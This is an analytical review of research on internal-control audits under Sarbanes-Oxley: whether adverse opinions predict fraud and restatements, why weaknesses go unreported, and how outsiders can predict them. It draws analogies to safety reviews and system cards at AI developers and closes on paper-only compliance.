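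Adverse opinions might also prompt lawyers or regulators to look for fraud, so that more is discovered even if no more exists. Donelson and colleagues read the first legal complaint or enforcement document in each of the 36 cases and found that only three mentioned the weakness. Dropping those three did not change the result. This makes the explanation less likely, but a lawyer could have acted on an opinion without citing it.

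They also compared F-scores, which use warning signs such as unusual sales growth to estimate how likely it is that a company has misstated its accounts. The average was 1.41 for companies with weaknesses and 0.60 for their matched counterparts. This difference is less persuasive because the F-score was not a statistically significant predictor of the frauds in this sample.

An earlier study was much less favorable. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 alleged frauds for COSO, a group of accounting bodies that publishes guidance on internal controls. Most of the frauds predated the control audits, so only 22 company-years had both fraudulent accounts and an auditor's opinion on controls. Investors got no warning from any of these opinions before the company began correcting its accounts. Ten of the opinions were clean. Another ten were adverse,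 but nine of those came after the company had restated its accounts, and the tenth came after it had amended its annual report because of problems the auditor found. The remaining two were clean at first, and the auditors reversed them after a restatement.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Donelson and colleagues' dating rule would probably exclude the ten adverse opinions, because the problems were already public. That leaves 12 opportunities to warn, and auditors missed all of them. If auditors really warn in 16% of such cases, there is still about a 12% chance that they would miss all 12. Beasley and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from so small a sample, and say their method cannot show whether control audits deter fraud.

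### Why company-wide weaknesses matter more

Some weaknesses that auditors report affect only one account or process, such as how a company counts its inventory. Others affect the whole company, such as a finance department without enough trained accountants or an audit committee that does not do its job. In 917 of the 1,488 adverse opinions, auditors reported at least one company-wide weakness. In the other 571, they reported only weaknesses in particular accounts or processes.

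For frauds already under way when the auditor gave the opinion, a company-wide weakness multiplied the odds of later discovery by about 2.4. Weaknesses in single processes had no detectable effect. Donelson and colleagues attribute the difference to the role of executives in these frauds. A chief financial officer who wants to inflate profits can overrule the clerk who approves invoices, so controls on invoices make little difference. Company-wide controls constrain the executives themselves, for example by letting internal auditors report directly to the board. If those controls are weak, an executive can falsify whichever account is most convenient.

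The researchers tested this explanation against two others. If executives were exploiting the process that the auditor had criticized, the fraud should appear in the same part of the accounts. It did in only 5 of the 27 cases in which the auditor issued an adverse opinion before an ongoing fraud was discovered. Weaknesses in revenue controls did not predict fraud either, even though most accounting frauds involve revenue.

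Donelson and colleagues found no significant link between weak controls and either frauds that began later or shareholder lawsuits unrelated to the accounts. Weak controls should predict both if they are simply a sign of dishonest or careless management, which was the other possible explanation. The results suggest instead that weak controls matter because of the opportunity they create while the fraud is going on.

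There is good evidence that company-wide weaknesses predict fraud, but much less evidence that weaknesses in single processes are harmless. The estimate for single processes is so imprecise that these weaknesses might cut the odds of fraud by more than half or more than double them. This range overlaps with the one for company-wide weaknesses, about 1.4 to 4.2 times the odds.

It is also unclear which company-wide controls matter. McInnis, one of the researchers, said in an interview that audit standards now focus more on top-level risks. Brooks, in *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, gives the lack of an independent internal auditor as an example of bad practice at the top. But only 33 opinions in the data criticized internal audit and 17 criticized the audit committee, while 748 mentioned accounting staff. The company-wide group therefore consists mainly of companies that had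 too few accountants or whose accountants lacked the right skills.

More recently, Manry, Huang and Yan (2023), in *Financial statement fraud litigation, material weaknesses, and board characteristics*, found that companies reporting control weaknesses were more likely to face fraud lawsuits afterwards, and that company-wide weaknesses had a stronger effect than weaknesses in single accounts. The effect of company-wide weaknesses was larger when directors sat on more outside boards, perhaps because busy directors have less time to supervise executives. Because the study measured lawsuits, some of the effect may come from lawyers paying closer attention to companies that have admitted a problem.

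If the same pattern holds for AI developers, readers of a review should worry more about a company whose executives can easily overrule its safety staff than about a gap in one test. No one has yet collected the data to check this.

### Fewer warnings since 2007

Auditors now issue adverse opinions less often than when the rules were new. In the data that Donelson and colleagues used, the share of opinions that were adverse fell from 16.5% for 2004 to 7.3% for 2007. Audit Analytics puts the share at 5.8% for 2021, up from 4.8% in 2019. The figures are not fully comparable because in 2020 regulators exempted some smaller companies, which tend to have weaker controls, from needing an auditor's opinion.

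Rice and Weber doubted that better controls explained the decline in flags in the early years, because the share of restating companies that had reported their existing weaknesses was also falling. When auditors flag fewer companies, more failures come without a warning, unless auditors get better at choosing which companies to flag. In the earlier example, flagged companies restated at twice the rate of the others and accounted for 18% of restatements. If auditors flagged only 5.8% of companies and those companies still restated at twice the rate of the others, that share would fall to 11%.

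A newer study by the Center for Audit Quality, an organization of auditing firms, found that control reports did not predict restatements, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends*. It also found that companies generally published reports of ineffective controls after announcing a restatement. This agrees with Rice and Weber's finding that warnings rarely come first. It does not rule out Feng and Li's result, since companies that report ineffective controls can be riskier than average even if most restatements come without a prior warning.

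Smaller companies publish management's own reports on internal controls without an auditor's opinion. In 2021, 40.4% of the smaller companies in Audit Analytics' data reported ineffective controls, compared with 5.3% of the largest group. Because so many small companies report ineffective controls, these reports are less useful for identifying the ones whose accounts are likely to prove wrong.

### What a clean opinion is worth

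Among the companies that Donelson and colleagues studied, the overall chance of a fraud coming to light within three years was 1.60%. The chance was 2.4% after an adverse opinion on internal controls and 1.50% after a clean one. An adverse opinion therefore changed the estimated chance of fraud about eight times as much as a clean one did.

Clean opinions were uninformative because auditors missed most of the frauds. If auditors had issued the same number of adverse opinions but covered 80% of the 225 company-years with a later fraud, fraud would have followed less than 0.4% of clean opinions.

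Even after an adverse opinion, the chance of fraud is only about one in forty. McInnis compared such an opinion to a food that doubles the risk of a rare cancer. An investor can still act on the warning at little cost by selling the shares, but companies that replaced their finance chief after every adverse opinion would nearly always remove someone who would not later be accused of fraud.

A recent change of auditor is a much simpler signal than an internal-control report, and it is about as good at picking out companies that will restate. The US audit regulator's *Data Points* (PCAOB) covers "Big R" restatements, the more serious kind, between 2005 and 2024. On average, 29% of the companies that made one had changed auditors in the year before, compared with 11% of companies in general. If 1% of all companies made such a restatement in a given year, the rate would be about 2.6% for those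 that had changed auditors and 0.8% for those that had not. Beasley and colleagues found a similar pattern in fraud cases: 26% of the companies changed auditors just before or during the fraud, compared with 12% of similar companies without fraud. Control audits cost far more than checking whether a company has changed auditors, so if they are worth the money, it is probably because they also lead companies to fix their controls.

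A company that receives a clean opinion after an adverse one may still be hiding a fraud. In the matched comparison, 35 company-years with a weakness preceded a fraud revelation, and in 18 of those cases the company received a clean opinion before the fraud came out. Donelson and colleagues suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the underlying problem. These 18 frauds took longer to come to light than the other 17, partly because a company could receive another opinion before the revelation only if the fraud stayed hidden until the next annual report.

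## Why do control weaknesses go unreported?

Investors learn of a control weakness only if someone finds it, grades it as material and discloses it. Rice and Weber's figure of 32.4% combines all three steps, so it does not show which step the other two-thirds of the weaknesses failed at. A regulator would need to know this to choose between training auditors to check the right controls and fining those who conceal flaws, since neither remedy does much about the other problem.

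### Three steps to a report

For a material weakness that exists,

chance of a report = *f* × *g* × *d*

where *f* is the chance that management or the auditor finds it, *g* is the chance that they grade it as material once they have found it, and *d* is the chance that they disclose it once they have graded it as material. The formula holds even if the steps influence one another, because each chance assumes success at the step before.

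Suppose that *f* is 0.7, *g* is 0.7 and *d* is 0.66. These values are invented, but their product is about 0.32, close to Rice and Weber's figure. Out of 100 weaknesses, people find 70, grade 49 as material and disclose 32. Investors never learn about two-thirds of the weaknesses, even though nobody does especially badly at any step. If people honestly disclosed every weakness they had graded as material, the total would rise only to 49. To report 90 of the 100, people would have to succeed about 97% of the time at every step.

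Very different rates can give the same total. If auditors and managers found only 35% of weaknesses, but graded 95% of those correctly and disclosed 97% of the correctly graded ones, they would again report 32 out of 100. Almost all the unreported weaknesses would then be ones they had failed to find.

An AI review could fail at the same three points:

| Step | Failure in a control audit | Counterpart in an AI review | How a researcher could detect it |
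|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Nobody examines the relevant control | The developer has no test for the relevant behavior | Compare the list of tests with later incidents |
| Grading | The auditor treats a material flaw as a lesser one | Staff see the behavior but grade it as minor | Compare the original grades with later incidents |
| Disclosing | The report omits a known material weakness | The system card omits a serious finding | Compare internal findings with the card |

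The accounting evidence is only an analogy, so it can't show how often AI reviews fail at each step. The last two comparisons also require internal records that developers seldom publish. An outsider who has only the system card would see a clean report in all three cases of failure.

### Finding the weakness

To audit controls over sales, an auditor traces transactions from the customer's order to the payment and works out where errors could enter. The auditor then selects the controls that ought to catch them, and tests whether those controls are well designed and whether staff carry them out. If the auditor selects the wrong controls, the tests are irrelevant. For example, an auditor might confirm that a manager approved every invoice but not check who can change the prices.

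This kind of mistake helps explain why so many weaknesses go unreported, according to Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*. They had confidential data from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, on control flaws at audited companies, both material weaknesses and lesser ones, and on the faults PCAOB inspectors had noted in the control audits. In another version of the paper, *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, they describe the problem as a failure "to identify the relevant internal controls to evaluate". They also point to auditors' incentives and lack of expertise, though they call that part of the analysis exploratory.

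In her 2015 speech *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control over Financial Reporting*, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel listed the selection of controls to test among the most frequent problems in the 2014 inspections. Audit teams often did not understand how transactions flowed through the company, and some chose controls that did not address fraud risks they had identified. At the four largest firms, inspectors found faults in the control work in 38 of 236 audits (16%) in 2010 and 76 of 211 (36%) in 2013. Part of that rise may reflect closer scrutiny, since the PCAOB began concentrating on control audits in 2010.

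Auditors can evidently find more control weaknesses when they search harder. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors issued more adverse opinions after inspectors criticized their work, and that these opinions were warranted. More recent inspection results are better, although they cover audits as a whole, not just audits of internal controls. The American Accounting Association (2025) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. The four largest firms improved so much in the reports published in August 2026 that a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), asked whether the results could be trusted.

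*Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) reports that auditors, rather than the companies themselves, detected about three-fourths of the control flaws that companies had not yet fixed. This doesn't show what share of all flaws auditors catch, because it counts only flaws that somebody found. If auditors find 45 flaws and companies find another 15, the auditors' share is 75% whether the companies have 100 flaws in total or 200, but auditors have found 45% of all flaws in the first case and only 22.5% in the second. The figure also leaves out flaws that companies found and fixed in time, so it understates how much companies contribute to detection.

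The two studies are compatible, since auditors can find most of the flaws that anyone finds and still overlook many others. Bedard and Graham's result makes those omissions more worrying, because companies seem unlikely to find what their auditors miss.

Some weaknesses are found only in a later year's audit. Calvin (2017), in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk in a Constrained Control Testing Environment*, examined 8,648 company-years between 2004 and 2013. Under the auditing standards of the time, an auditor who found a material weakness "should" test the accounts more thoroughly but only "may" look for other weak controls. Calvin argues that auditors who are short of time or staff postpone that wider search until the next year's audit. Companies that reported a weakness one year were more likely to report new ones the next. These new weaknesses were associated with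 errors in the earlier year's accounts, so they had probably existed then too. The pattern was stronger at companies with 60 days to file their accounts than at those with 75.

Calvin also looked at companies that restated their accounts. In the year of the error, auditors had reported a weakness in the same part of the accounts in only about 4% of cases. They reported one within the next three years in about 30%, and took longer or never did in the other 66%. Calvin concludes that auditors may be following the standards and still missing most weaknesses in their first year. Some of the delay could have another cause, because a restatement can itself prompt an auditor to report the weakness behind it.

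An AI developer may have more trouble finding weaknesses than an auditor does. An auditor can start from a company's transaction records, but no developer has a complete list of what people will ask a new model to do. A test for weapons knowledge won't show how the model treats a distressed user after several hours of conversation. If the comparison holds, many AI incidents should involve behavior that no one tested for, and relatively few should involve concealed findings.

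### Grading it as material

Auditors sort control flaws into three grades: ordinary deficiencies, significant deficiencies and material weaknesses. Only a material weakness leads to an adverse opinion, so if an auditor grades one as a significant deficiency, the opinion won't warn of it. Under the original rules, quoted in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2005), a flaw was a significant deficiency if there was "more than a remote likelihood" that a misstatement would get through and be "more than inconsequential". The grade thus depends on forecasts of how likely a misstatement is and how large it would be.

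Forecasts of errors are easy to dispute before any error has occurred. Franzel said staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, were surprised how rarely managers identified a material weakness when there had been no material misstatement. She had also heard that auditors struggled to persuade clients that such a weakness could exist. If people call a control materially weak only after an error, readers of the control report get no warning of that error.

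Auditors often approve a company's controls even when an error in its accounts is known. Among companies with an auditor's opinion on controls that announced a restatement in 2014, more than 76% received a clean opinion for that year, according to the PCAOB speech. Some may have repaired their controls since the year of the error, but Franzel still thought the figures pointed to undisclosed weaknesses. Ignorance of the error cannot explain why such weaknesses went unreported, because the companies had announced the restatements themselves.

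Experiments suggest that auditors grade flaws too leniently partly because management often gives its own grade first. *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008) found that knowing management's grade influenced auditors' initial assessments without their intending it. The effect weakened when the researchers asked auditors to write down how likely the flaw was to cause a misstatement and how large the misstatement would be.

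Deadlines are the other reason. *Do Auditors’ Perceptions of Materiality Change in Response to Approaching Deadlines?* (Bennett, 2012) gave about 120 auditors a case in which a credit manager was supposed to check every new customer before a sale. An audit team had sampled 30 customers and found no evidence of a check for three, although its plan tolerated only one failure. The credit manager called these lapses random occurrences. The study varied whether the team discovered them in October, in December, or in January after the financial year had ended, and whether the auditor or the client had delayed the testing.

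Auditors rated the flaw as less material when they discovered it in December and the delay was their own fault. They were also willing to retest fewer customers and accept a higher rate of failure. They had a practical reason to be lenient, because the credit manager assessed about four new customers a week, so a full retest of 30 would take more than seven weeks, and only four weeks remained before year-end. Without a successful retest, a material weakness would mean an adverse opinion. In January, after the deadline had passed, auditors rated the flaw as more material, even though they still had reason to want a clean opinion.

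Both pressures could arise in an AI review. A developer's own staff usually grade a finding before any outsider sees it, and a launch date leaves little time to retrain and retest a model. Researchers could easily adapt Earley and colleagues' design by giving outside reviewers the same test results, showing the developer's grade to only half of them, and checking whether that half grades the findings more leniently.

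### Disclosing it

A manager or auditor who has found a material weakness may still prefer not to report it. Rice and Weber looked for such incentives by comparing the restating companies that had reported their weaknesses with those that had not. Companies were less likely to have reported if they

- needed to raise money from outside investors or lenders
- were large
- paid their auditor high fees for work other than the audit
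- used one of the largest audit firms.

Calvin cites studies that link reported weaknesses to falls in share prices and higher borrowing costs, so a company about to raise money by selling shares has a reason to stay silent. An auditor paid high fees for other work has more to lose by upsetting the client. Conversely, companies were more likely to report a weakness if they were in financial distress, had reported problems before, had received more audit work, or had recently changed managers or auditors. New managers may find it easier to admit to a problem they did not create.

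These are correlations, and some of the factors could affect whether a company finds a weakness as well as whether it discloses one. A large company, for instance, has more controls to search. The result for large audit firms is especially uncertain, as Rice and Weber acknowledge, because auditors also influence which companies have to restate. If large audit firms more often get errors corrected before publication, the sample includes the audits where they missed errors but few of the audits where they caught them.

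*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls in their initial SOX 404 reviews?* finds a similar pattern when it compares 56 companies that first reported effective controls for 2004 and later amended their reports with 344 that disclosed the weakness at once. The companies that amended their reports were more likely to be large, to use one of the four biggest audit firms and to pay a high share of their fees for non-audit work. This comparison, too, includes only weaknesses that eventually came to light.

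Auditors may also lose business by reporting weaknesses. Researchers analyzed about 5,000 office-years of data (one audit office in one year) from 2004 to 2016 and concluded that the audit market penalizes auditors who report weaknesses, according to CFO Dive. Rowe, one of the researchers, said that many auditors already factored concern over retaliation into their daily decisions.

### The price of a warning

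One might expect companies that gave no warning to suffer more when their accounts proved wrong. Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, found no evidence of this. Of the 659 companies they studied, all of which restated between late 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not. The 134 generally fared worse. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* gives the differences:

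| After the restatement | How much more likely for companies that had warned |
|---|---|
| Class action lawsuit | 5 to 10% |
| Change of chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15 to 26% |
| Change of auditor | 6 to 9% |
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |

The researchers adjusted for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction to the restatement. They found the same pattern in cases with signs of deliberate misstatement, where we would most expect regulators to punish a failure to report weaknesses. The evidence on SEC action was weaker than the rest.

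The researchers' explanation is that a warning deprives executives of a defense. Investors who sue over false accounts must show intent, and an executive who reported weak controls can't plausibly claim to have known nothing about them. The admission also helps the SEC. Weber told the UConn School of Business, in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), that the researchers had expected light penalties for companies that kept quiet, but in many cases found the opposite. The companies that warned may instead have had worse managers in ways the adjustments missed, in which case some of the dismissals would have happened anyway.

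The study compares only companies that restated, so it does not show that warning of weaknesses is a bad choice overall. Suppose the chance of a lawsuit after a restatement is 30% for a company that stayed silent and 40% for one that warned. If each has a 10% chance of restating, the overall chance of being sued is 3% for the silent company and 4% for the one that warned. But if the warning leads the company to repair its controls and halves its chance of restating, its overall chance of being sued falls to 2%. With these invented figures, warning lowers the overall risk of a lawsuit if it cuts the chance of a restatement by more than a quarter. An executive who expects to leave before the repairs take effect may consider only the higher chance of a lawsuit after a restatement.

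The penalties may also discourage executives from looking for weaknesses. Executives who know about a weakness must disclose it or break the law, but they can truthfully plead ignorance if they never look. Incentives that seem to affect only *d* may therefore partly explain a low *f*.

Only 20% of the 659 companies had warned of a control weakness, compared with 32.4% in Rice and Weber's earlier study, mainly because the earlier study left out companies with no known weakness. Of the 525 that gave no warning, 314 admitted to a weakness when they restated and 211 did not. Without those 211, 134 of 448 companies had warned, or 30%. The small remaining gap could come from the different years covered, since the share of companies that reported weaknesses was falling. Whether 20% or 30% is the better estimate depends on how many of the 211 had a material weakness that nobody acknowledged.

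AI developers could face a similar penalty if a system card that names a danger is later used as evidence that the developer knew about it. A cautious lawyer might then recommend vaguer wording or advise against running the test. Outside evaluators who depend on developers for access or fees might hesitate to report weaknesses for the same reason as auditors. Researchers could check for this penalty by comparing the consequences of incidents for developers that had disclosed the risk and developers that had not, but there are still too few cases for a study like Rice and colleagues'.

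### When reporting makes auditors more lenient

More reporting would not necessarily make accounts more accurate. In *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting on Auditors’ Acceptance of Aggressive Client Reporting*, Bauer, Bucaro and Estep (2020) told some experienced auditors that their team had decided to report a material weakness, and others that it had none to report. Those whose team was reporting a weakness were more willing to accept the client's optimistic estimate of the value of its aging inventory. A second experiment, with more senior auditors, gave the same result.

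The researchers attribute this to psychological licensing, in which people who have done one thing dutifully feel freer to be lax about the next. Auditors who had warned investors about the controls may have felt less need to argue over the accounts. Reminding them beforehand of the goal of audit quality reduced the effect. However, the reminder may have made auditors more lenient when they had no weakness to report, so the researchers suggest giving it only after an auditor has decided to report one.

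If auditors behave this way on real audits, licensing could partly explain why companies with reported weaknesses restate more often. An adverse opinion would then predict errors partly because it makes the auditor less strict. Similarly, a manager at an AI company might approve a risky release more readily because the system card is frank about the risks.

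## Can control weaknesses be predicted from outside the company?

Outsiders can partly predict control weaknesses. Public facts such as size and profits help predict which companies will report a material weakness, and models built from such facts predict later restatements better than chance. The predictions are less accurate when researchers test them on later years. Many of the models are also trained on reported weaknesses, so they may classify a company that fails to report a weakness as one with sound controls.

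### From company facts to a probability

Ge and McVay built an early model in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, using disclosures from 2002 to 2004, just before SOX 404 reports began. Their data covered 5,077 companies, of which 222 had disclosed a material weakness. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up points for each fact about a company and converts the total score into a probability:

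probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score))

The researchers ranked companies by size and profitability, from 0 for the lowest tenth to 9 for the highest. In one version of the model, the score starts at −3.57. It falls by 0.109 for each step up in size and 0.136 for each step up in profitability. It rises by 0.50 if the company's accounts involve foreign currencies and 0.62 if it uses one of six large audit firms.

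Leaving aside the model's adjustments for age, industry and number of business segments, a company with a large auditor and foreign-currency accounts that is in the lowest tenth for both size and profitability has a score of −3.57 + 0.50 + 0.62 = −2.45. That score gives a 7.9% probability of disclosing a weakness. On the same basis, the probability is 0.6% for a company with a large auditor and no foreign-currency accounts that is in the highest tenth for both. The first company is about 14 times as likely as the second to disclose a weakness, but 92% of companies like it would not disclose one.

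Ge and McVay also read 261 companies' descriptions of their weaknesses and found that most came from spending too little on accounting, often because the company lacked qualified staff. Outsiders can rarely count a company's accountants, so models predict weaknesses from facts that tend to accompany a shortage. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, studied 779 companies that disclosed weaknesses and found much the same predictors, along with rapid growth and restructuring.

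| Company fact | Why its controls might be weaker |
|---|---|
| Small size | Too few staff to have one person check another's work |
| Youth | Procedures are new and employees have less experience |
| Losses | Managers spend what money they have on staying in business |
| Complexity | More divisions and currencies create more places for errors |
| Rapid growth | Transactions may increase faster than the accounting staff |
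| Restructuring | Layoffs may remove the people who carried out the checks |

Doyle and colleagues found that companies with company-wide weaknesses were smaller, younger and financially weaker, while those with weaknesses in particular accounts were financially healthy but had complex, quickly changing operations. Company-wide weaknesses are the ones linked to later fraud, so an investor worried about fraud should probably give more weight to small size and losses than to complexity.

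A company's own history may be a better guide than any of these facts. According to Audit Analytics, 76% of the management reports that found ineffective controls in 2025 were repeats. If 200 of 1,000 companies reported ineffective controls in each of two years, and 76% of the second year's 200 had also done so in the first, then a company that reported them in the first year would have a 76% chance of doing so again, compared with 6% for the others. Any new model should predict better than the simple rule that a company will repeat last year's result, although that rule can't predict a company's first report of ineffective controls.

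*The Effect of Changes in Internal Control Systems on Audit Risk* (Olbrich, 2025) cites research suggesting that high audit fees one year can signal a reported control weakness the next. The proposed explanation is that auditors notice a growing risk and charge for the extra work before the problem is serious enough to report.

### Testing a model on later years

Researchers often measure a model by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 0.65 means that, given one company that later restated its accounts and one that did not, the model scores the restating company higher 65% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

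For a yes-or-no signal, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so we can calculate it for the signals in earlier sections. In Donelson and colleagues' data, adverse opinions had a sensitivity of 16% and a specificity of 90% for later fraud, which gives an AUC of 0.53. The PCAOB's figures on recent auditor changes give an AUC of about 0.59 for serious restatements. Fraud and restatements are different outcomes, but neither signal ranks companies well.

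A fair test uses only what an investor would have known at the time. In *Financial misstatement detection* (2021), Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues trained models on three years of annual reports and tested them on the following year's, then moved the window forward a year and repeated the test. Many earlier studies had assigned reports to training and testing at random, which makes the task too easy. One misstatement often affects several years of accounts, so a model trained on a company's false 2004 report can recognize the company in its 2003 report.

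Even when the models were trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, their predictions depended partly on which company was involved. A model given only each company's name did almost as well as one given management's discussion of the results. The researchers then relabeled as clean any misstatement in the training years that would not have been discovered in time to train the model. This changed the labels of almost 40% of the known misstatements, and the text model's performance dropped sharply. Leaving the two most recent years, when most of the undiscovered misstatements occurred, out of the training data made the predictions even worse, perhaps because older patterns no longer applied.

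### How well the newest models do

The I-score estimates how likely a company is to have a material weakness in a given year. Navarro-Velez, Roberts and colleagues report in *Predicting Internal Control Over Financial Reporting Quality* that the score predicts both weaknesses and restatements and significantly outperforms earlier scores across several time periods. A statistically significant improvement may still be small, so an investor would also need to know how many flagged companies have a weakness.

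Audit Analytics sells a model that predicts the risk of a material weakness from warning signs such as late filings and the departure of a finance chief. It reports that 23 of the 25 companies with the highest predicted risk reported a material weakness the following year. That positive predictive value of 92% applies only to the very top of the list. Audit Analytics counted 1,391 companies with reported weaknesses in the year it published the result, so no list of 25 could include even 2% of them. The model's warning signs also include existing control problems, so some of the 23 may have been repeat cases.

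Other new models predict misstatements directly. In *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning*, Parker, Jiang and colleagues designed a model that keeps updating as new data arrive. They found that it predicted misstatements one and two years ahead better than existing models did. According to Frost (2026), they used more than 59,000 observations from 2001 to 2014, and the most useful predictors included how long the auditor had served the company, how the auditor's non-audit fees ranked and how volatile the company's share price was.

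*Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) reports that its model was 73.24% accurate on companies not used to train it. The model correctly forecast 90.58% of misreporting companies one year ahead, 83.61% two years ahead and 74.14% three or more years ahead. All three rates exceed the overall accuracy, so the model must have classified fewer than 73.24% of the other companies correctly. If 1% of companies misreport, as in Zavitsanos and colleagues' data, at most about 3% of the companies it flags one year ahead would go on to misreport.

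*Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) compared 109 calls that came before a restatement with 218 calls by similar companies that had no known restatement. On these calls, executives discuss results with financial analysts. A model using only public facts had an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.73). When the researchers trained it on cases up to 2019 and tested it on later ones, the AUC fell to 0.59, about the same as when a recent change of auditor was the predictor. The comparison calls came from the same quarter and usually the same industry, so the model might do better across the whole market, where it could also use differences between industries.

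Most of the model's predictive power came from basic company characteristics such as size and losses. Late filings and auditor changes together reached an AUC of only 0.55. Adding the F-score, which Dechow et al. (2011) developed to flag misstatements, made almost no difference, and adding the words executives used on the calls produced no detectable gain.

A large language model did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.67, when given call transcripts with the names removed. But it could identify the exact company in 66% of them, and it scored 0.65 when given only the company's name and the date of the call. The model came out in 2026, after the restatements, so its training data may have included which companies had restated.

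### Who has a weakness and who reports it

A model trained on reported weaknesses predicts whether a company will report one, so it cannot separate the chance that a weakness exists from the chance that someone finds it, grades it as material and discloses it. For example, if 20% of small companies have a material weakness and a quarter of those report it, 5% of small companies report one. If 8% of large companies have a material weakness and three-quarters of those report it, 6% of large companies report one. The model would rank the large companies as riskier, even though weaknesses are two and a half times as common among the small ones.

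This may explain why Ge and McVay's model adds points for a large auditor. If the first company in the earlier example moved to a small audit firm, its predicted probability would fall from 7.9% to 4.4%, even though its controls would be no better. The researchers suggest that large firms search harder for weaknesses because they have more resources and face greater legal liability. Rice and Weber's results suggest the opposite, since restating companies that used the largest audit firms were less likely to have reported their weaknesses.

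The points for losses are also ambiguous. A struggling company may spend too little on its controls, or its auditor may examine them more carefully because the company is struggling.

Testing a model against restatements partly addresses the problem. If the I-score reflected only which companies are willing to report weaknesses, it probably wouldn't predict whose accounts later prove wrong. But companies can correct only the errors that someone finds, so a strict auditor could produce both more weakness reports and more restatements. Some weakness reports also result from restatements. A better test would be whether, among companies that had reported effective controls, those with high scores restated more often. If they did, the model would be identifying risks that were missing from the control reports.

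Another approach is to train the model to treat companies with no known misstatement as unlabeled instead of clean, as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) does. The same method could be applied to control weaknesses. Suppose that 10% of all companies have a weakness, and that a model flags 80% of the known cases and 17% of all companies. If it catches hidden cases at the same rate, correct flags make up 8% of all companies (80% of 10%). The remaining flags, 9% of all companies, are false alarms, so the model wrongly flags one in ten companies with sound controls. A researcher can therefore estimate the false alarm rate without a list of companies known to be sound.

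However, the estimated false alarm rate depends on how common weaknesses are. If the true figure were 20% instead of 10%, the same model would have a false alarm rate of about 1%. Companies with hidden weaknesses may also look more like sound companies than those with known weaknesses do. If so, the model would catch fewer of them, and the estimated false alarm rate would be too low. Zavitsanos and Paliouras designed their method to give extra weight to cases that are hard to tell apart, and they report that it matched or beat the best existing methods.

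### An equivalent for AI developers

It is unclear whether anyone has built a comparable model for AI developers, or has checked published ratings of their safety practices against later incidents. One such rating is the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gives leading developers letter grades. A good grade is only an opinion about a developer's practices until someone shows that developers with good grades have fewer or less serious incidents.

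The accounting models suggest some predictors to try for AI developers. Frequent releases resemble rapid growth, since staff may have less time to test each model. However, a developer with more models in use will also have more incidents, even if each model is equally safe. Safety staffing is the closest counterpart to the number of qualified accountants, but it would be hard to compare across developers because they can decide for themselves which employees count as safety staff.

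Past incidents might be the best predictor of control weaknesses, as past weaknesses are in accounting. Changes to a risk framework are harder to interpret, because the number of versions a developer issues does not show whether the rules became stricter or looser. Researchers would have to classify each change before looking at the incidents that followed.

Business strategy would probably be a less useful predictor. *Business Strategy, Internal Control over Financial Reporting, and Audit Reporting Quality* found that companies pursuing innovation were more likely to report material weaknesses, and less likely to fix them, than companies focused on efficiency. Most frontier AI developers pursue innovation, so the finding may be a reason to worry about all of them but would not help much in ranking them.

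Reporting bias could be worse for AI incidents than in accounting. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents and discloses 8, while another has 20 and discloses 4. A model trained on disclosed incidents would rate the first developer as twice as risky, though it had half as many incidents as the second. A rating that rewarded openness would appear to fail, because the more open developer would have more known incidents. Researchers could reduce this bias by counting only incidents that outsiders discovered, for example through court cases, much as accounting researchers use restatements to check a model trained on weakness reports.

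The small number of developers is harder to overcome. With so few companies, a model could base its predictions only on which ones had incidents in the past, like the misstatement model that was given only company names. A rating could also look accurate by chance. If three of six developers have a serious incident next year, a meaningless rating has a 1 in 20 chance of putting exactly those three at the bottom, so a researcher who tried 20 such ratings should expect about one to look perfect. The researcher could guard against this by publishing a single rating, along with the rules for counting incidents, before the year begins.

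## When is compliance only on paper?

Paper compliance means meeting a rule in documents without changing the conduct the rule targets. A developer could publish a risk framework, test every model and issue each system card on time, yet release the same models on the same dates as it would have without the framework. Its documents would probably also make poor forecasts, because people who write a review only to satisfy a rule have little reason to find problems.

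### Why organizations keep rules and work apart

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt policies, departments and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and that having these structures helps an organization win trust and money. But official rules often get in the way of daily work, so managers let practice differ from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers also avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. For example, a school may check carefully that its teachers hold the right certificates, but check much less carefully what its pupils learn.

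Michael Power, an accounting professor, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why inspectors often fail to prevent compliance that exists only on paper. Examining the work itself is expensive, so auditors examine the organization's systems for controlling the work, which leave records. Organizations respond by producing records that auditors can check, and the audit can become a ritual that reassures people without revealing much about the work.

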